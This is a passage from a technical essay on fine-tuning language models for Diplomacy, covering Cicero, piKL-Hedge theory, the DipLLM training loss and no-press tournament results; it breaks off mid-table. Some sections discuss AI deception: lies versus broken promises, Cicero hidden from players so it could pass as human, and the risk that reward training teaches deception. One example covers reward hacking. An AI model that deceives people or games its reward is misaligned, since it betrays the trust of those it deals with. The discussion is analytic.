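# Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of general language models for Diplomacy

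## The game, Cicero, and how a language model is trained to play

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game in which the great powers of Europe before the First World War form and betray alliances. Allan Calhamer designed it in 1954 and published it in 1959. The game has no dice, and players spend much of their time talking in private because none of them can get far alone. AI researchers have used it as a test for decades. In 2022 a team at Meta presented Cicero, an agent that negotiated with strangers online and finished ahead of most of them. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero as a system with many specialised parts. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cicero's practice games used up to 448 graphics processors.

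A newer, cheaper approach is to take a general language model, a neural network trained to continue text of every kind, and train it a little further for Diplomacy. The data for this extra training can come from records of human games, the output of a search program, or the results of the model's own play.

### The rules

The seven powers are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 regions, and 34 of them are supply centres, which are used for scoring. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright. Under the Wizards of the Coast rulebook, a power has one unit, either an army or a fleet, for each centre it controlled at the end of the last autumn turn, so there are never more than 34 units on the board.

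Play begins in 1901, and each year has a spring and an autumn turn. Players first talk privately in pairs, then write one order for each of their units. All the orders take effect at once. An order tells a unit to hold, to move to a neighbouring region, to support another unit's hold or move, or (for a fleet) to convoy an army across water. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), players may discuss planned orders, truces, promises about later years, or whether a third player can be trusted, and nothing they say is binding. Richard Sharp's book *The Game of Diplomacy* describes the simplest strategy as an alliance between two players who help each other grow, each confident of turning on the other when the time comes.

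Players call this form of the game full-press. In no-press Diplomacy, they send no messages and only submit orders, but they can still use those orders to signal. Xu and colleagues give the example of Russia ordering support for an English attack that cannot happen. The order has no effect on the board, but England can infer from it where Russia's sympathies lie.

### One turn at Munich

Suppose a German army is in Munich, a supply centre that France wants. A French army is in Burgundy and an Italian army is in Tyrol, both of which border Munich.

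According to the quick-start rules from Renegade Game Studios, each unit moves or holds with a strength of one, and support from other units adds to that. If France orders its army from Burgundy to Munich while the German army there holds, the attack fails because the strengths are equal. If Italy also sends an army from Tyrol to Munich that turn, all three units have a strength of one and nobody moves. France enters Munich only if Italy instead orders Tyrol to support the exact move from Burgundy to Munich. The attack then has a strength of two against one, and the German army must retreat or leave the board.

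Germany can also use another player's help to defend Munich. When a supporting unit is attacked, its support no longer counts, and the variant rules from Renegade Game Studios call that support "cut". The army in Munich cannot cut Italy's support, because an attack from the region under assault leaves the support intact. An Austrian army in Vienna can cut it by moving on Tyrol. The Austrian attack fails one against one, but Italy's support is cut and the French army stays in Burgundy. The fight over one region now involves four players, each of whom must commit orders without seeing anyone else's.

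The same turn shows why the game is hard to compute. Xu and colleagues estimate that a unit has about 26 possible orders. Three units then allow 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 combinations, and ten units allow about 140 trillion. They put the number of joint choices per turn at between 10^21 and 10^64 across the game. The upper figure presumably describes crowded positions where units have many more possible orders, since 34 units with 26 orders each give only about 10^48. No program can compare all these combinations one by one, and the value of most of them depends on the orders that six other players write.

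### Keeping score

Few games end with a player on 18 centres. Tournaments therefore stop play at a fixed date and divide the credit, and Cicero's games stopped at the end of 1908. The usual method is the sum-of-squares score, a player's squared centre count divided by the sum of everybody's squared counts:

score of player *i* = C_i² / (C_1² + C_2² + … + C_7²)

If a game stops with the seven players on 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the squares are 100, 64, 36, 25, 9, 4 and 0, which add up to 238. The leader scores 100/238, or 42.0%, with only 29% of the centres. The runner-up scores 26.9% and the player on two centres 1.7%. If the leader had taken one more centre from the player on six, the leader's score would be 121/248, or 48.8%. Squaring rewards a dominant position heavily and gives the leader good reason to turn on a weak ally late in the game. In Cicero's setting, an outright win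 overrides the formula, and the winner scores 100% while everyone else scores nothing.

Researchers commonly compare two agents with a one-against-six test, in which one agent plays a single power and copies of the other play the remaining six. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so the average is 1/7, about 14.3%. Two equally good agents should both average this score once the lone agent has played each power. A score reliably above 14.3% means that the lone agent does better than the six copies.

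Agent A may beat parity against six copies of B by exploiting a habit they all share, and B may do the same against six copies of A. In that case, neither is simply the stronger player. A fair comparison therefore requires running the test in both directions, and preferably against a mixed field as well.

### How Cicero works

Cicero's messages come from a language model based on R2C2, which has 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and was first trained on ordinary internet text. The Meta team trained it further on records of 125,261 games from the site webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included conversation, with 12,901,662 messages in all. The model learned to predict the next message a human player wrote, given the board, the past orders, the conversation so far and a rating of the player's skill. Cicero therefore already contains a fine-tuned language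 model. It differs from the cheaper agents that came later in also having a planner, and specialised components around both the planner and the language model.

The planner decides Cicero's moves. It first predicts what each of the other players will do, using a model of how people act in similar positions after similar conversations. It then shifts each prediction towards orders that would benefit that player, with a penalty for departing far from how people play. Finally, it picks Cicero's own orders based on these predictions. The planner repeats this whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, so a reply from England can change the plan within the turn. The algorithm, piKL, is in the same family as the piKL-Hedge search that later produced training data for DipLLM, a fine-tuned general model.

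For each message, Cicero's planner gives the language model what Bakhtin and colleagues call an intent, meaning the orders that Cicero plans to submit and the orders that it is trying to get the recipient to submit. If the intent is for Cicero to take Bulgaria with the recipient's help, for example, the language model writes a request for support into Bulgaria. To choose the recipient's orders, the planner considers only those that the recipient might plausibly accept and picks the ones with the highest value for Cicero.

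To test what this link adds, two expert players, both among the paper's authors, rated messages in 126 game situations without knowing which version of the model had written them. When the model saw the board but no intent, 83% of its messages fitted the agent's plan. When it also saw the intent, 93% did, and the share of notably high-quality messages rose from 29% to 37%. The sample is small and the raters were insiders, but an improvement is what one would expect. The planner works out which moves are legal and sensible, so the language model doesn't have to, whereas a general model must do this itself.

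Cicero filtered the language model's messages before sending them to other players. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense, and in the league games they rejected 53% of the messages that the model produced. A further check removed messages that would make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. Another estimated how each of eight candidate messages would change the recipient's behaviour, and in sensitive situations it discarded the three that would most harm Cicero's position, for example by telling a neighbour where Cicero was about to attack.

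Cicero played 40 games between 19 August and 13 October 2022, in an online league with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play. Its mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played five or more.

Cicero achieved this strong result under particular conditions. The team didn't tell players before a game that one of the seven was a program, because it wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human and feared that people would gang up on it. The turns were also short, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped hide Cicero's occasional blunders and contradictions. They expect formats with longer negotiation to be harder.

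### How a language model learns the game

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further to reproduce given examples. The model reads an input, here a description of the position, and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the model to make the piece in the example more probable, which lowers the negative natural logarithm of that probability. This value is 2.3 when the model gives the right piece a 10% chance, 0.69 at 50%, and zero at 100%.

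Adjusting billions of parameters takes a lot of memory, and LoRA is the common way to reduce it. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. A typical block of weights in a mid-sized model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA can represent the change to that grid as the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together have about 131,000 numbers, less than a hundredth as many. Xu and colleagues used LoRA to train DipLLM from Llama 3 8B, an openly available Meta model with eight billion parameters.

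Reinforcement learning does not need examples to copy. The model acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. In Diplomacy, the reward might be the final score or the centres gained in a year. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which such training produced behaviour its designers did not want. It illustrates the mechanism with a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and may learn to hide things in the wrong cupboards, which earns reward without doing what the designer intended.

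For Diplomacy, then, a training signal can come from three places, and each has its own ceiling.

A model trained on human games learns to play and write as people do. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, fine-tuned language models on messages from webDiplomacy to bring their negotiating style closer to that of human players. Imitation alone does not train a model to do better than its examples, which is the reason Bakhtin and colleagues give for adding a planner.

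A search program can find better orders than those in the human examples. It spends computing time on each position, adjusting the players' policies against one another (a policy gives a probability to every possible action), and ends with stronger orders than it started with. A language model can then learn to produce these orders directly. But the search needs an estimate of how good each position is, and the estimator must be trained first.

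Training on game reward requires neither human records nor a search program, and in principle it can produce the strongest play. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, some forms of self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, lead towards a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee does not hold in Diplomacy, because allies matter. Members of the Meta team had earlier built a self-play agent that was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly in games with several people, because it had learned conventions that no human ally shared. For Cicero, they therefore penalised departures from human behaviour during self-play.

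Cicero used all three sources: human games for its messages, self-play reward for its estimates of a position's value, and search for its moves. The agents that need less compute usually combine one or two of these in a single model.

### Lies, broken promises and withheld plans

In the Munich example, Italy writes to France before orders are due: "Tyrol will support you into Munich." When the turn resolves, the Italian army has held instead, and the French attack has failed.

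This could have happened in two ways. Italy may have already agreed with Germany to stay out and written to France to waste a French turn. In that case Italy lied, because it misstated its intention when it sent the message. Or Italy may have meant what it wrote, but broken its promise by changing its orders when Germany offered help against Austria ten minutes later.

In a third case, Italy withholds a plan without saying anything false. It supports France into Munich as it said it would, but in the same turn it moves another army from Piedmont into Marseilles, a French centre, without having mentioned the move. If France had asked whether the army in Piedmont would stay there and Italy had said yes, that would have been a lie.

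| Case | Message to France | Italy's plan at the time of sending | Italy's orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept promise | Tyrol will support you | Support | Support |
| Lie | Tyrol will support you | Hold | Hold |
| Broken promise | Tyrol will support you | Support | Hold |
| Lie that comes true | Tyrol will support you | Hold | Support |
| Withheld plan | Tyrol will support you | Support, and take Marseilles | Support, and take Marseilles |

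If researchers compare only messages with orders, they will mistake a sincere promise that was later broken for a lie, and they will count a lie as honest if the sender ends up doing what they said. Telling these cases apart requires three records: the message, the sender's plan when they sent it, and the orders they finally submitted.

The plan is the difficult one because records of human games do not contain it. When Bakhtin and colleagues prepared their training data, they observed that a player's orders may not match a message, either because the message was dishonest or because later messages changed the player's mind. To filter out dishonest messages, they used a model to estimate how likely the other player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores. This is a sensible way to clean a dataset, but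 it would not count lies reliably, because a lie and a broken promise look the same to the other player.

Cicero's planner chooses its intended orders before each message, so a log of its games can record every message alongside the plan at that moment. Bakhtin and colleagues describe its dialogue as largely honest, and checking that claim would require such a log. A general language model has no separate planner. An experimenter can ask it for provisional orders before each message or read its written reasoning, but neither is certain to show what determines the orders it finally submits.

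The worth of the cheaper route depends partly on how close a general language model comes to Cicero's strength after training on human games, search output or game reward, and in which form of the game. A high score in no-press play is evidence only about the model's moves, while Cicero scored 25.8% in games where it negotiated with people. The worth of the route also depends on whether the model is honest with other players. Training could teach it to deceive them, because the sum-of-squares score counts a centre the same whether it was won with a loyal ally or by deceiving one, and human players, whose messages serve as training examples, lie to each other as part of the game.

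## Theory of turning equilibrium search into a training target

DipLLM can choose its orders without any search during play because a search program, piKL-Hedge, supplied its training data. The quality of its play therefore depends on what piKL-Hedge computes and on how much of the result the model learns in training. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, designed piKL-Hedge to play strongly while still resembling human players.

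### What piKL-Hedge computes

In this section, an action is a complete set of orders for all of a player's units in one turn. The search starts from a neural network trained on human games to predict players' actions. In the version by Jacob and colleagues, the network generates up to 30 likely actions for each of the seven players, and the search considers only those. The network also supplies the anchor policy τ, which gives the probability that a human would choose each candidate action. A second network estimates how well each player will do from any given board.

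The search then runs in rounds. In each round, every player draws one action at random from their current policy. For each action a player could have chosen against the other six players' drawn actions, the program works out the resulting board and estimates its value. Q(a) is the average of these values for action a over all rounds so far. Each player's policy for the next round favours actions with a high Q. To build DipLLM's training data, Xu and colleagues ran 256 rounds with 50 candidate actions and took the values from a network trained earlier by reinforcement learning.

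Without an anchor, this procedure is an older algorithm called Hedge. Jacob and colleagues added a penalty, so that each player now maximises

expected value − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's policy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of π(a) × log[π(a)/τ(a)] over all actions. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the clearest form of the resulting update:

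π(a) ∝ exp{ [Q(a) + λ log τ(a)] / (κ + λ) }

The term κ shrinks towards zero over the rounds, leaving a policy proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), which is the human probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the action's value.

Suppose France has two candidate actions. Human players choose the first 80% of the time, but its expected score is 20%, while the second's is 30%. With λ = 1, the penalty for departing from human play dominates, and the second action gets a probability of 22%, close to the human 20%. Its probability rises to 40% with λ = 0.1 and to more than 99.9% with λ = 0.01. Lowering λ therefore moves the policy away from human play and toward the action with the higher expected score.

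Jacob and colleagues tested both ends of this range in no-press games. At λ = 0.1, the search predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation network, and against six copies of that network it scored 1.4 times as much as a seventh copy did. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without an anchor and predicted human orders better. This gain from weak human regularisation would be surprising in chess, but it makes sense in Diplomacy, where a player needs others to understand what it is doing.

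Xu and colleagues write the policy that DipLLM should learn in a shorter form:

π*(a) ∝ exp{ β log τ(a) + Q(a) }

They describe β as controlling the relative influence of the anchor and the reward, and set it to 0.1. Their short formula leaves out the division by κ + λ, and the omission matters. For France's two actions, the formula with β = 0.1 gives 51% and 49%. Raising the human probabilities to the power 0.1 turns 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.98 and 0.85, which almost erases the human preference, while a ten-point difference in score changes exp(Q) by only about a tenth. Raising β doesn't restore the human policy either. At β = 10, the formula picks the first action almost every time, although people pick it 80% of the time.

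The short formula would give sensible results if Q had already been rescaled to make its differences larger. Xu and colleagues do not give the scale of Q, and they took most of their search settings from Jacob and colleagues, so they may have left out the division only as shorthand. However, the proofs about piKL-Hedge apply to the update that includes the division.

### One decision for each unit

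There are far too many possible actions to choose among in one step, so Xu and colleagues have the language model order one unit at a time, with the earlier orders in its prompt. In their sample prompt, Turkey has already ordered three units, two of which support an attack on Greece by the fleet in the Ionian Sea. The model must choose one of six orders for that fleet, and the two supports are wasted unless it picks the move to Greece.

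Each of these decisions needs its own target. Call exp{β log τ(a) + Q(a)} the weight of the action a. For unit d, Xu and colleagues define the value of an order as

Q^d = log of the summed weights of all actions that contain the earlier orders and this order

The sum runs over everything the remaining units might still do. For the last unit nothing remains, so Q^d is simply the log of a single weight. The unit's target policy then turns these values into probabilities:

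π^d = exp(Q^d) / (sum of exp(Q^d) over all orders open to unit d)

Theorem 1 in the DipLLM paper states that multiplying these unit policies together gives exactly the joint policy π*. To see why, let W_d be the total weight of all actions that agree with the first d orders. W_0 is the total weight of all actions, and W_D, where D is the number of units, is the weight of the action the player chooses.

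The numerator of π^d is W_d, because the exponential undoes the logarithm. The denominator adds up the weights for every order unit d could have received, which restores everything that was still open before its turn, so it equals W_(d−1). The product is therefore

(W_1/W_0) × (W_2/W_1) × … × (W_D/W_(D−1)) = W_D/W_0

All the intermediate terms cancel, and W_D/W_0 is the joint probability of the chosen action.

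The theorem is the chain rule of probability. It holds for any set of weights and any sequence in which a player orders its units, and it doesn't depend on any property of Diplomacy or equilibria. It also applies to a language model that writes all its orders in one text, since that model also produces them piece by piece. The theorem therefore cannot explain why DipLLM played much better when it decided unit by unit. The more likely reason is that each prompt only requires the model to choose one unit's order from a short list.

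### Two armies with two orders each

Suppose France has armies in Burgundy and the Ruhr, both next to Munich. The army in Burgundy can move to Munich or hold, and the army in the Ruhr can support that move or hold. The weights are as follows.

| Burgundy | Ruhr | Weight | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Support | 6 | 60% |
| Move | Hold | 2 | 20% |
| Hold | Support | 1 | 10% |
| Hold | Hold | 1 | 10% |

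The model chooses Burgundy's order first. The joint orders in which Burgundy moves have weights of 6 and 2, a total of 8, and those in which it holds have weights of 1 and 1, a total of 2. Burgundy should therefore move with probability 8/10. If it moves, the Ruhr army should support with probability 6/8. The product is 8/10 × 6/8 = 6/10, the joint probability in the table.

Burgundy's 80% already reflects what the Ruhr army will probably do. If the weight of moving without support had been 0 instead of 2, Burgundy's move would have had a weight of 6 out of 8, or 75%.

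### From the target to the training loss

Xu and colleagues train the language model to match π^d by minimising the KL divergence from π^d to the model. This divergence is the sum of π^d × log π^d minus the sum of π^d × log(model's probability). The first sum does not depend on the model, so minimising the divergence means maximising the second. For the Ruhr army after a move, the second sum is 0.75 × log p + 0.25 × log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of supporting. It is largest at p = 0.75, the target probability.

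The loss that they finally use looks different. It maximises the average, over logged decisions, of

log(model's probability of the logged order) × exp(Q^d)

Unlike the exact formula, this one drops the denominator of π^d, averages over logged orders instead of summing over all orders, and uses an approximate Q^d. The calculations that follow apply the published equations to the two French armies and are not in the DipLLM paper.

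#### The missing denominator

Without the denominator, the Ruhr army's 0.75 and 0.25 become 6 and 2. The objective still peaks at 75%, so the change would not affect a model that could fit every position separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all positions and has to compromise between them, and some positions now count for more than others. If Q is a share of the final score, exp(Q) is about 1.65 times as large for a player who expects 60% as for one who expects 10%. Training thus leans somewhat towards positions in which the player is already winning. The distortion is mild, but it could matter most for a weak power fighting to survive.

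#### The lower bound

Computing Q^d exactly for the first of ten units would require summing over trillions of combinations of orders for the other nine. Xu and colleagues replace the sum with a single term, the value of the whole logged action, Q(a) + β log τ(a). One term cannot exceed the total, so this is a lower bound. They also call the bound tight and write that it is achieved exactly when the logged action is the best one.

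The best action achieves exactly the largest term, and the sum is larger whenever any other combination has some weight. If Burgundy moves, the sum is 8 but the largest term is 6, and if it holds, the sum is 2 but the largest term is 1. Training on the largest term would make Burgundy move with probability 6/7, or about 86%, instead of 80%. This error favours orders that lead to one excellent plan over orders that keep several decent plans open.

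The saving may also be smaller than it appears. If the sum runs only over the 50 candidate actions the search considered, it has at most 50 terms, and the search has already computed a value for each action.

In the loss, though, the bound can do less harm than the 86% suggests. It depends on the whole action, so every unit's decision within one logged action gets the same weight. The units' log probabilities add up to the log probability of the joint action, so the loss trains the model on whole actions, each with its own weight. If the data contained the four French actions equally often, their total weights would be in the ratio 6:2:1:1 and the model would learn the target exactly, because adding the loss over repeated examples would supply the sum that the bound leaves out.

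#### Counting the value twice

The result therefore depends on how often each action appears in the data. Suppose the logged actions are random draws from π*. Then 100 records of this position would contain about 60 of the first action, 20 of the second, and 10 of each of the others. The loss multiplies these counts by 6, 2, 1 and 1, which gives 360, 40, 10 and 10. The model would learn to support with probability 360/(360 + 40), or 90%, where the target is 75%.

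| Logged actions | Weighted in the loss | Burgundy moves | Ruhr supports after a move | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact target | – | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| All four equally often | Yes | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Drawn from the target | No | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Drawn from the target | Yes | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Only the best action | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sampling from the target makes good actions more frequent, so also weighting by exp(Q^d) counts their advantage twice. This doubles both terms in the exponent of the formula for π*, to 2β log τ + 2Q. The balance between human play and value stays the same, but the policy concentrates much more heavily on its most likely actions.

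The DipLLM paper gives conflicting accounts of where the logged actions come from. In the main text, DipNet, a small network trained on human games, first plays games to collect positions. The search then assigns values, and the actions used for the approximation are drawn from π*, in which case the value counts twice. In the appendix, the logged action is the one the search found to maximise Q + β log τ, so the model would learn a single answer for each position. If the log instead held DipNet's own moves, the model would learn a policy proportional to τ × τ^β × exp(Q), which is far closer to human play than the target. The text does not resolve the conflict, but the code that built the dataset would.

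Xu and colleagues compare the trained model with the search policy on the opening turn. They report that the search favours two actions and that fine-tuning raised the model's probability of both. This is some evidence that the training target wasn't a single best action, although repeated searches of the same opening could have produced different winners. The comparison doesn't show whether the model matches the search policy or puts too much probability on its favoured actions, since fine-tuning would raise the probability of both actions in either case. The paper also mistakenly describes the actions as England's. They are moves by the army in Munich, which belongs to Germany at the start of the game.

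An over-sharp model isn't necessarily a worse player, because it chooses the strongest action more often and an opponent that does not adapt cannot exploit its predictability. Against players who learn its habits, predictability is a weakness, because all orders resolve at once. Bakhtin and colleagues had used a cleaner loss for the smaller network that proposes actions to their search. This loss sums over the candidate actions and weights each by its equilibrium probability alone, so it counts the value once, without an extra factor of exp(Q).

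### What Theorem 2 proves

The second theorem of the DipLLM paper concerns Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, a player can gain at most ε. Theorem 2 states that if two players in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, both update their policies with the per-unit target, their average policies approach an approximate equilibrium with

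ε = the larger of the two players' β × δ, where δ = log(1 / probability of the least human-like action under τ)

The proof uses Jacob and colleagues' earlier result that piKL-Hedge reaches an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. By Theorem 1, this result also holds when the action is split into units. Neither player can therefore gain by switching policies in the penalised game. Any gain from switching in the original game comes from removing the penalty, so it is at most β times the divergence of the new policy from τ. This divergence is largest, at δ, when the player always chooses the action that human players choose least.

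At DipLLM's setting of β = 0.1, the theorem gives little assurance even for two players. If the least human-like candidate has a probability of 1%, δ is 4.6 and ε is 0.46. On a scale where a loss is 0, an even game 0.5 and a win 1, a bound that large would allow an opponent to move from an even game to a nearly certain win. At β = 0.001 the bound would be 0.005, which is small enough to be useful. The actual policies may be far better than the bound guarantees.

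The theorem of Jacob and colleagues also assumes a single round of simultaneous choices with known payoffs, whereas a turn of Diplomacy is followed by many others, whose value a network estimates. The guarantee covers policies averaged over many rounds of updating, but Xu and colleagues model their target on the final policy of the search. For two players, the Diplodocus paper by Bakhtin and colleagues partly closes this gap by proving that the final policies also converge, again for the update with the division. Neither theorem covers the errors of a language model that learns once from a fixed dataset through the loss above.

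### What remains unproved for seven players

Theorem 2 does not apply to the full game of Diplomacy. With more than two players, Hedge is only known to reach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. That pattern may depend on players coordinating their choices, but in no-press Diplomacy they must write their orders separately.

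In a made-up example, France and Italy can each attack Munich, attack Vienna or play safe. Both score 1 if they attack the same place and 0 if they attack different places. Playing safe scores 0.6 whatever the other does. Suppose that over the search's rounds they attacked Munich together half the time and Vienna together the other half. Both scored 1 in every round, and neither could have done better with a fixed choice, so the pattern meets the definition.

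If each player follows its average policy independently, choosing Munich or Vienna at random, their choices match only half the time and they score 0.5 on average. Either would do better by playing safe, so the two policies are not an equilibrium. Even a language model that learned France's average policy perfectly would learn a policy that France could improve on.

Jacob and colleagues do prove one result for any number of players, a limit on how far the average policy diverges from the anchor τ. The limit is about the largest possible reward divided by λ. For a reward of at most 1 and λ = 0.1, it is 10, which is loose enough to allow a policy that always plays an action human players choose with probability 1 in 22,000. Their experimental measurements of human likeness are better evidence than this theorem that the policy plays like humans.

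Xu and colleagues justify the step from two players to seven by citing earlier work, including the Diplodocus paper, as evidence that insights from two-player theory carry over well. The Diplodocus paper is more mixed on this point. In it, Bakhtin and colleagues write that even infinite computing power would not solve the problem of self-play agents learning conventions that people don't share.

Their evidence includes DORA, the Meta team's earlier self-play agent, which excelled only in two-player games. In a no-press tournament with 62 people, DORA averaged 13% over 50 games, slightly below parity, and ranked 32nd among the 43 participants who had played at least five games. Starting self-play from a human imitation policy did not solve the problem. DNVI, which was trained this way, scored 15% in a mixed pool of programs, where two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

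Diplodocus kept a human anchor throughout its self-play and used several values of λ at once. It modelled the other players as a mixture of types, some close to human habit and some more focused on maximizing value, while its own policy used a very small λ. Its two versions averaged scores of 27% and 26% in the same tournament, higher than anyone else who had played more than two games. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too wide to show that it beats the best human players.

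This supports anchored search as a practical method for seven-player games, and so supports Xu and colleagues' choice of piKL-Hedge as a teacher. But the successful agent still searched on every turn, and it used separate settings for predicting other players and for choosing its own orders. DipLLM learns from a search with a single β of 0.1, and it normally plays without any search to correct its mistakes.

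## Tournaments without messages between DipLLM and Cicero

Xu and colleagues tested DipLLM only in no-press games, so its games against Cicero measure only the quality of orders. They used the one-against-six test. In the main comparison, neither agent searched during play, and each produced its orders directly from the position.

The DipLLM paper gives two reasons for leaving out search. Search is slow, and a contest without it is fair because every agent could add it later. The second reason is debatable because DipLLM was trained to reproduce what a search would find, while Cicero was designed to have a planner correct its networks' first guesses on every turn.

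### The scores

Xu and colleagues say they use five specialised opponents but describe only four: Cicero, DipNet, and Meta's two self-play agents, DORA and DNVI. They also tested two language-model opponents, one that relied on prompting alone and one fine-tuned to write all its orders in a single step. Both did badly, and Xu and colleagues dropped them to keep the pool competitive. The remaining five agents then played one another.

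| Agent | Sum-of-squares score | Won | Survived without winning | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% | 22.3% | 50.3% | 27.4% |
| Cicero | 20.8% | 20.5% | 50.1% | 29.4% |
| DNVI | 6.6% | 4.3% | 35.8% | 59.9% |
| DORA | 5.7% | 4.7% | 33.0% | 62.3% |
| DipNet | 1.8% | 1.1% | 30.1% | 68.8% |

DipLLM leads Cicero by 2.2 points in score and 1.8 points in wins. The two survive about equally often, so DipLLM's advantage comes from winning a few games in which Cicero would have lost all its centres. The other three agents are far behind both.

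These scores are not on the same scale as Cicero's 25.8% against people, because that league gave a winner 100%, while Xu and colleagues apply the sum-of-squares formula to every game. Under their scoring, a winner with 18 centres whose rivals hold 10 and 6 gets 324/460, or 70%. Their games can also run longer. League games stopped at the end of 1908, but Xu and colleagues describe a game in which DipLLM was still fighting in 1910.

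DipLLM's lead over Cicero is probably real, but the published standard errors make it look more certain than it is. Xu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.1 points for DipLLM's score and 0.3 for Cicero's, which would put the gap at about seven standard errors. Other standard errors in the same row are inconsistent with each other. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard error depends only on the rate and the number of games. An error of 0.7 points on DipLLM's survival rate implies about 5,100 games, while an error of 0.1 on its elimination rate implies nearly 200,000, though both rates come from the same games. Xu and colleagues say only that they played "numerous" games. If they played about 5,100, the lead in wins is a little over two standard errors.

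### Why the pool matters

An agent's score in a mixed pool is an average over the opponents it meets, so it depends on the mix. DipLLM scored 29.4% against six copies of DipNet and 16.7% against six copies of an agent that was almost certainly Cicero. With no change in how it plays, DipLLM would average about 23% in a pool split equally between these opponents, about 26% if three games in four were against DipNet, and about 20% if three in four were against the other agent.

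The ranking can also change with the mix of opponents. Suppose agent A scores 30% against weak opponents and 10% against strong ones, while agent B scores 22% and 16%. In an even mix, A leads by 20% to 19%. If three quarters of the opponents are strong, B leads by 17.5% to 15%.

This happened when Bakhtin and colleagues tested ways of training the network that estimates a position's value. Cicero's method was much better than the one that had produced Diplodocus, Meta's strongest no-press agent, against opponents that coordinated their orders, but the Diplodocus method scored higher in a pool of agents that searched and chose their orders independently. The results of their simulated games with messages depended just as much on the opponent. Against six agents that imitated human players, the lone agent did better the more messages it sent, almost regardless of their content, but extra messages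 made a negligible difference against six copies of Cicero.

In the DipLLM pool, three of the five agents scored below 7%, so some of DipLLM's lead over Cicero may come from beating weak opponents more thoroughly. DipLLM's score of 16.7% in direct play against Cicero is better evidence of which is stronger. It is 2.4 points above parity, a modest advantage over whichever version of Cicero DipLLM played.

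### Which part of Cicero played

Cicero consists of many models, and Xu and colleagues do not specify which of them they ran. They describe DipLLM's opponent as a model with 2.7 billion parameters, which is the size of the language model that writes Cicero's messages (Meta, 2022). That model would not be used in a game without messages.

Two other parts of Cicero can produce orders without a search. One is a language model, trained to imitate people, that predicts every player's orders from the board and the conversation. The other is a small network that doesn't take the conversation as input. Self-play reinforcement learning improved it beyond imitation, and the planner uses this network to suggest orders and predict what other players will do.

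The small network is the more likely candidate. It needs no messages, and the Cicero in the table is much stronger than DipNet, which only imitates people. According to the supplement by Bakhtin and colleagues, the network has ten blocks with 224 channels each. This implies roughly 2.5 million weights, about a thousandth of 2.7 billion, not counting the part that outputs the orders.

If this identification is right, the main comparison is fairer in one respect than it first appears, because the small network was trained, much as DipLLM was, to predict the policy found by a human-anchored search. DipLLM, a general language model more than a thousand times larger, scored 2.2 points more.

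In another respect, the comparison disadvantages Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues trained the small network for games with messages, and throughout reinforcement learning they set its input to indicate that players could talk. The network predicts the orders of all seven players jointly, including the coordination that private conversations would produce. When six separate copies play without messages, one copy may order support for an attack that another did not choose, just as France and Italy may fail to coordinate if each chooses between Munich and Vienna alone. Any support wasted this way helps the single DipLLM player, but nobody has measured by how much.

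### Cicero with search switched on

Xu and colleagues then played DipLLM, still without search, against six copies of Cicero with search, and varied the number of search steps. They report that DipLLM stayed above 14.3% at every setting.

The result would be impressive if Cicero's search had been close to full strength. In its league games, Cicero ran 256 rounds of search with each of the other players in turn, choosing among 35 candidate actions per player. In full-press play, searching in pairs is meant to keep France, for example, from reacting inside the search to an attack that Italy and Austria have privately agreed on. Without messages there are no private agreements to protect, so a search over all seven players at once, as in Diplodocus, is the more natural choice.

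The search that Xu and colleagues used is also uncertain. They associate Cicero with an algorithm called CoShar-piKL, which adjusts all players' orders jointly. Bakhtin and colleagues write in their supplement that this algorithm requires too much computation to run in Diplomacy. Cicero's reinforcement learning used a simplified version instead, and its search during play used the pairwise method.

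Xu and colleagues also write that DipLLM needs only 10–20% of Cicero's inference time, the time an agent takes to produce its orders for a turn. They don't report times in seconds, the hardware or the number of search steps for this comparison. The claim makes sense only for Cicero with search, because a network with a few million weights that processes the board once will be much faster than a language model with eight billion weights that processes a long prompt for every unit.

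The claims about strength and speed therefore probably concern different versions of Cicero. In the main table, DipLLM has a small lead over a network that takes less compute to run. It is also faster than a version of Cicero that uses search, but that version's strength in no-press games is unclear. The speed advantage is still useful to anyone who wants to avoid search during play.

### The conflicting appendix table

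In an appendix, Xu and colleagues report results for DipLLM with search. They name the opponent as DipNet in the text but as Cicero in the table's caption.

| DipLLM's search steps | Score | Won | Survived without winning | Eliminated | Sum of last three |
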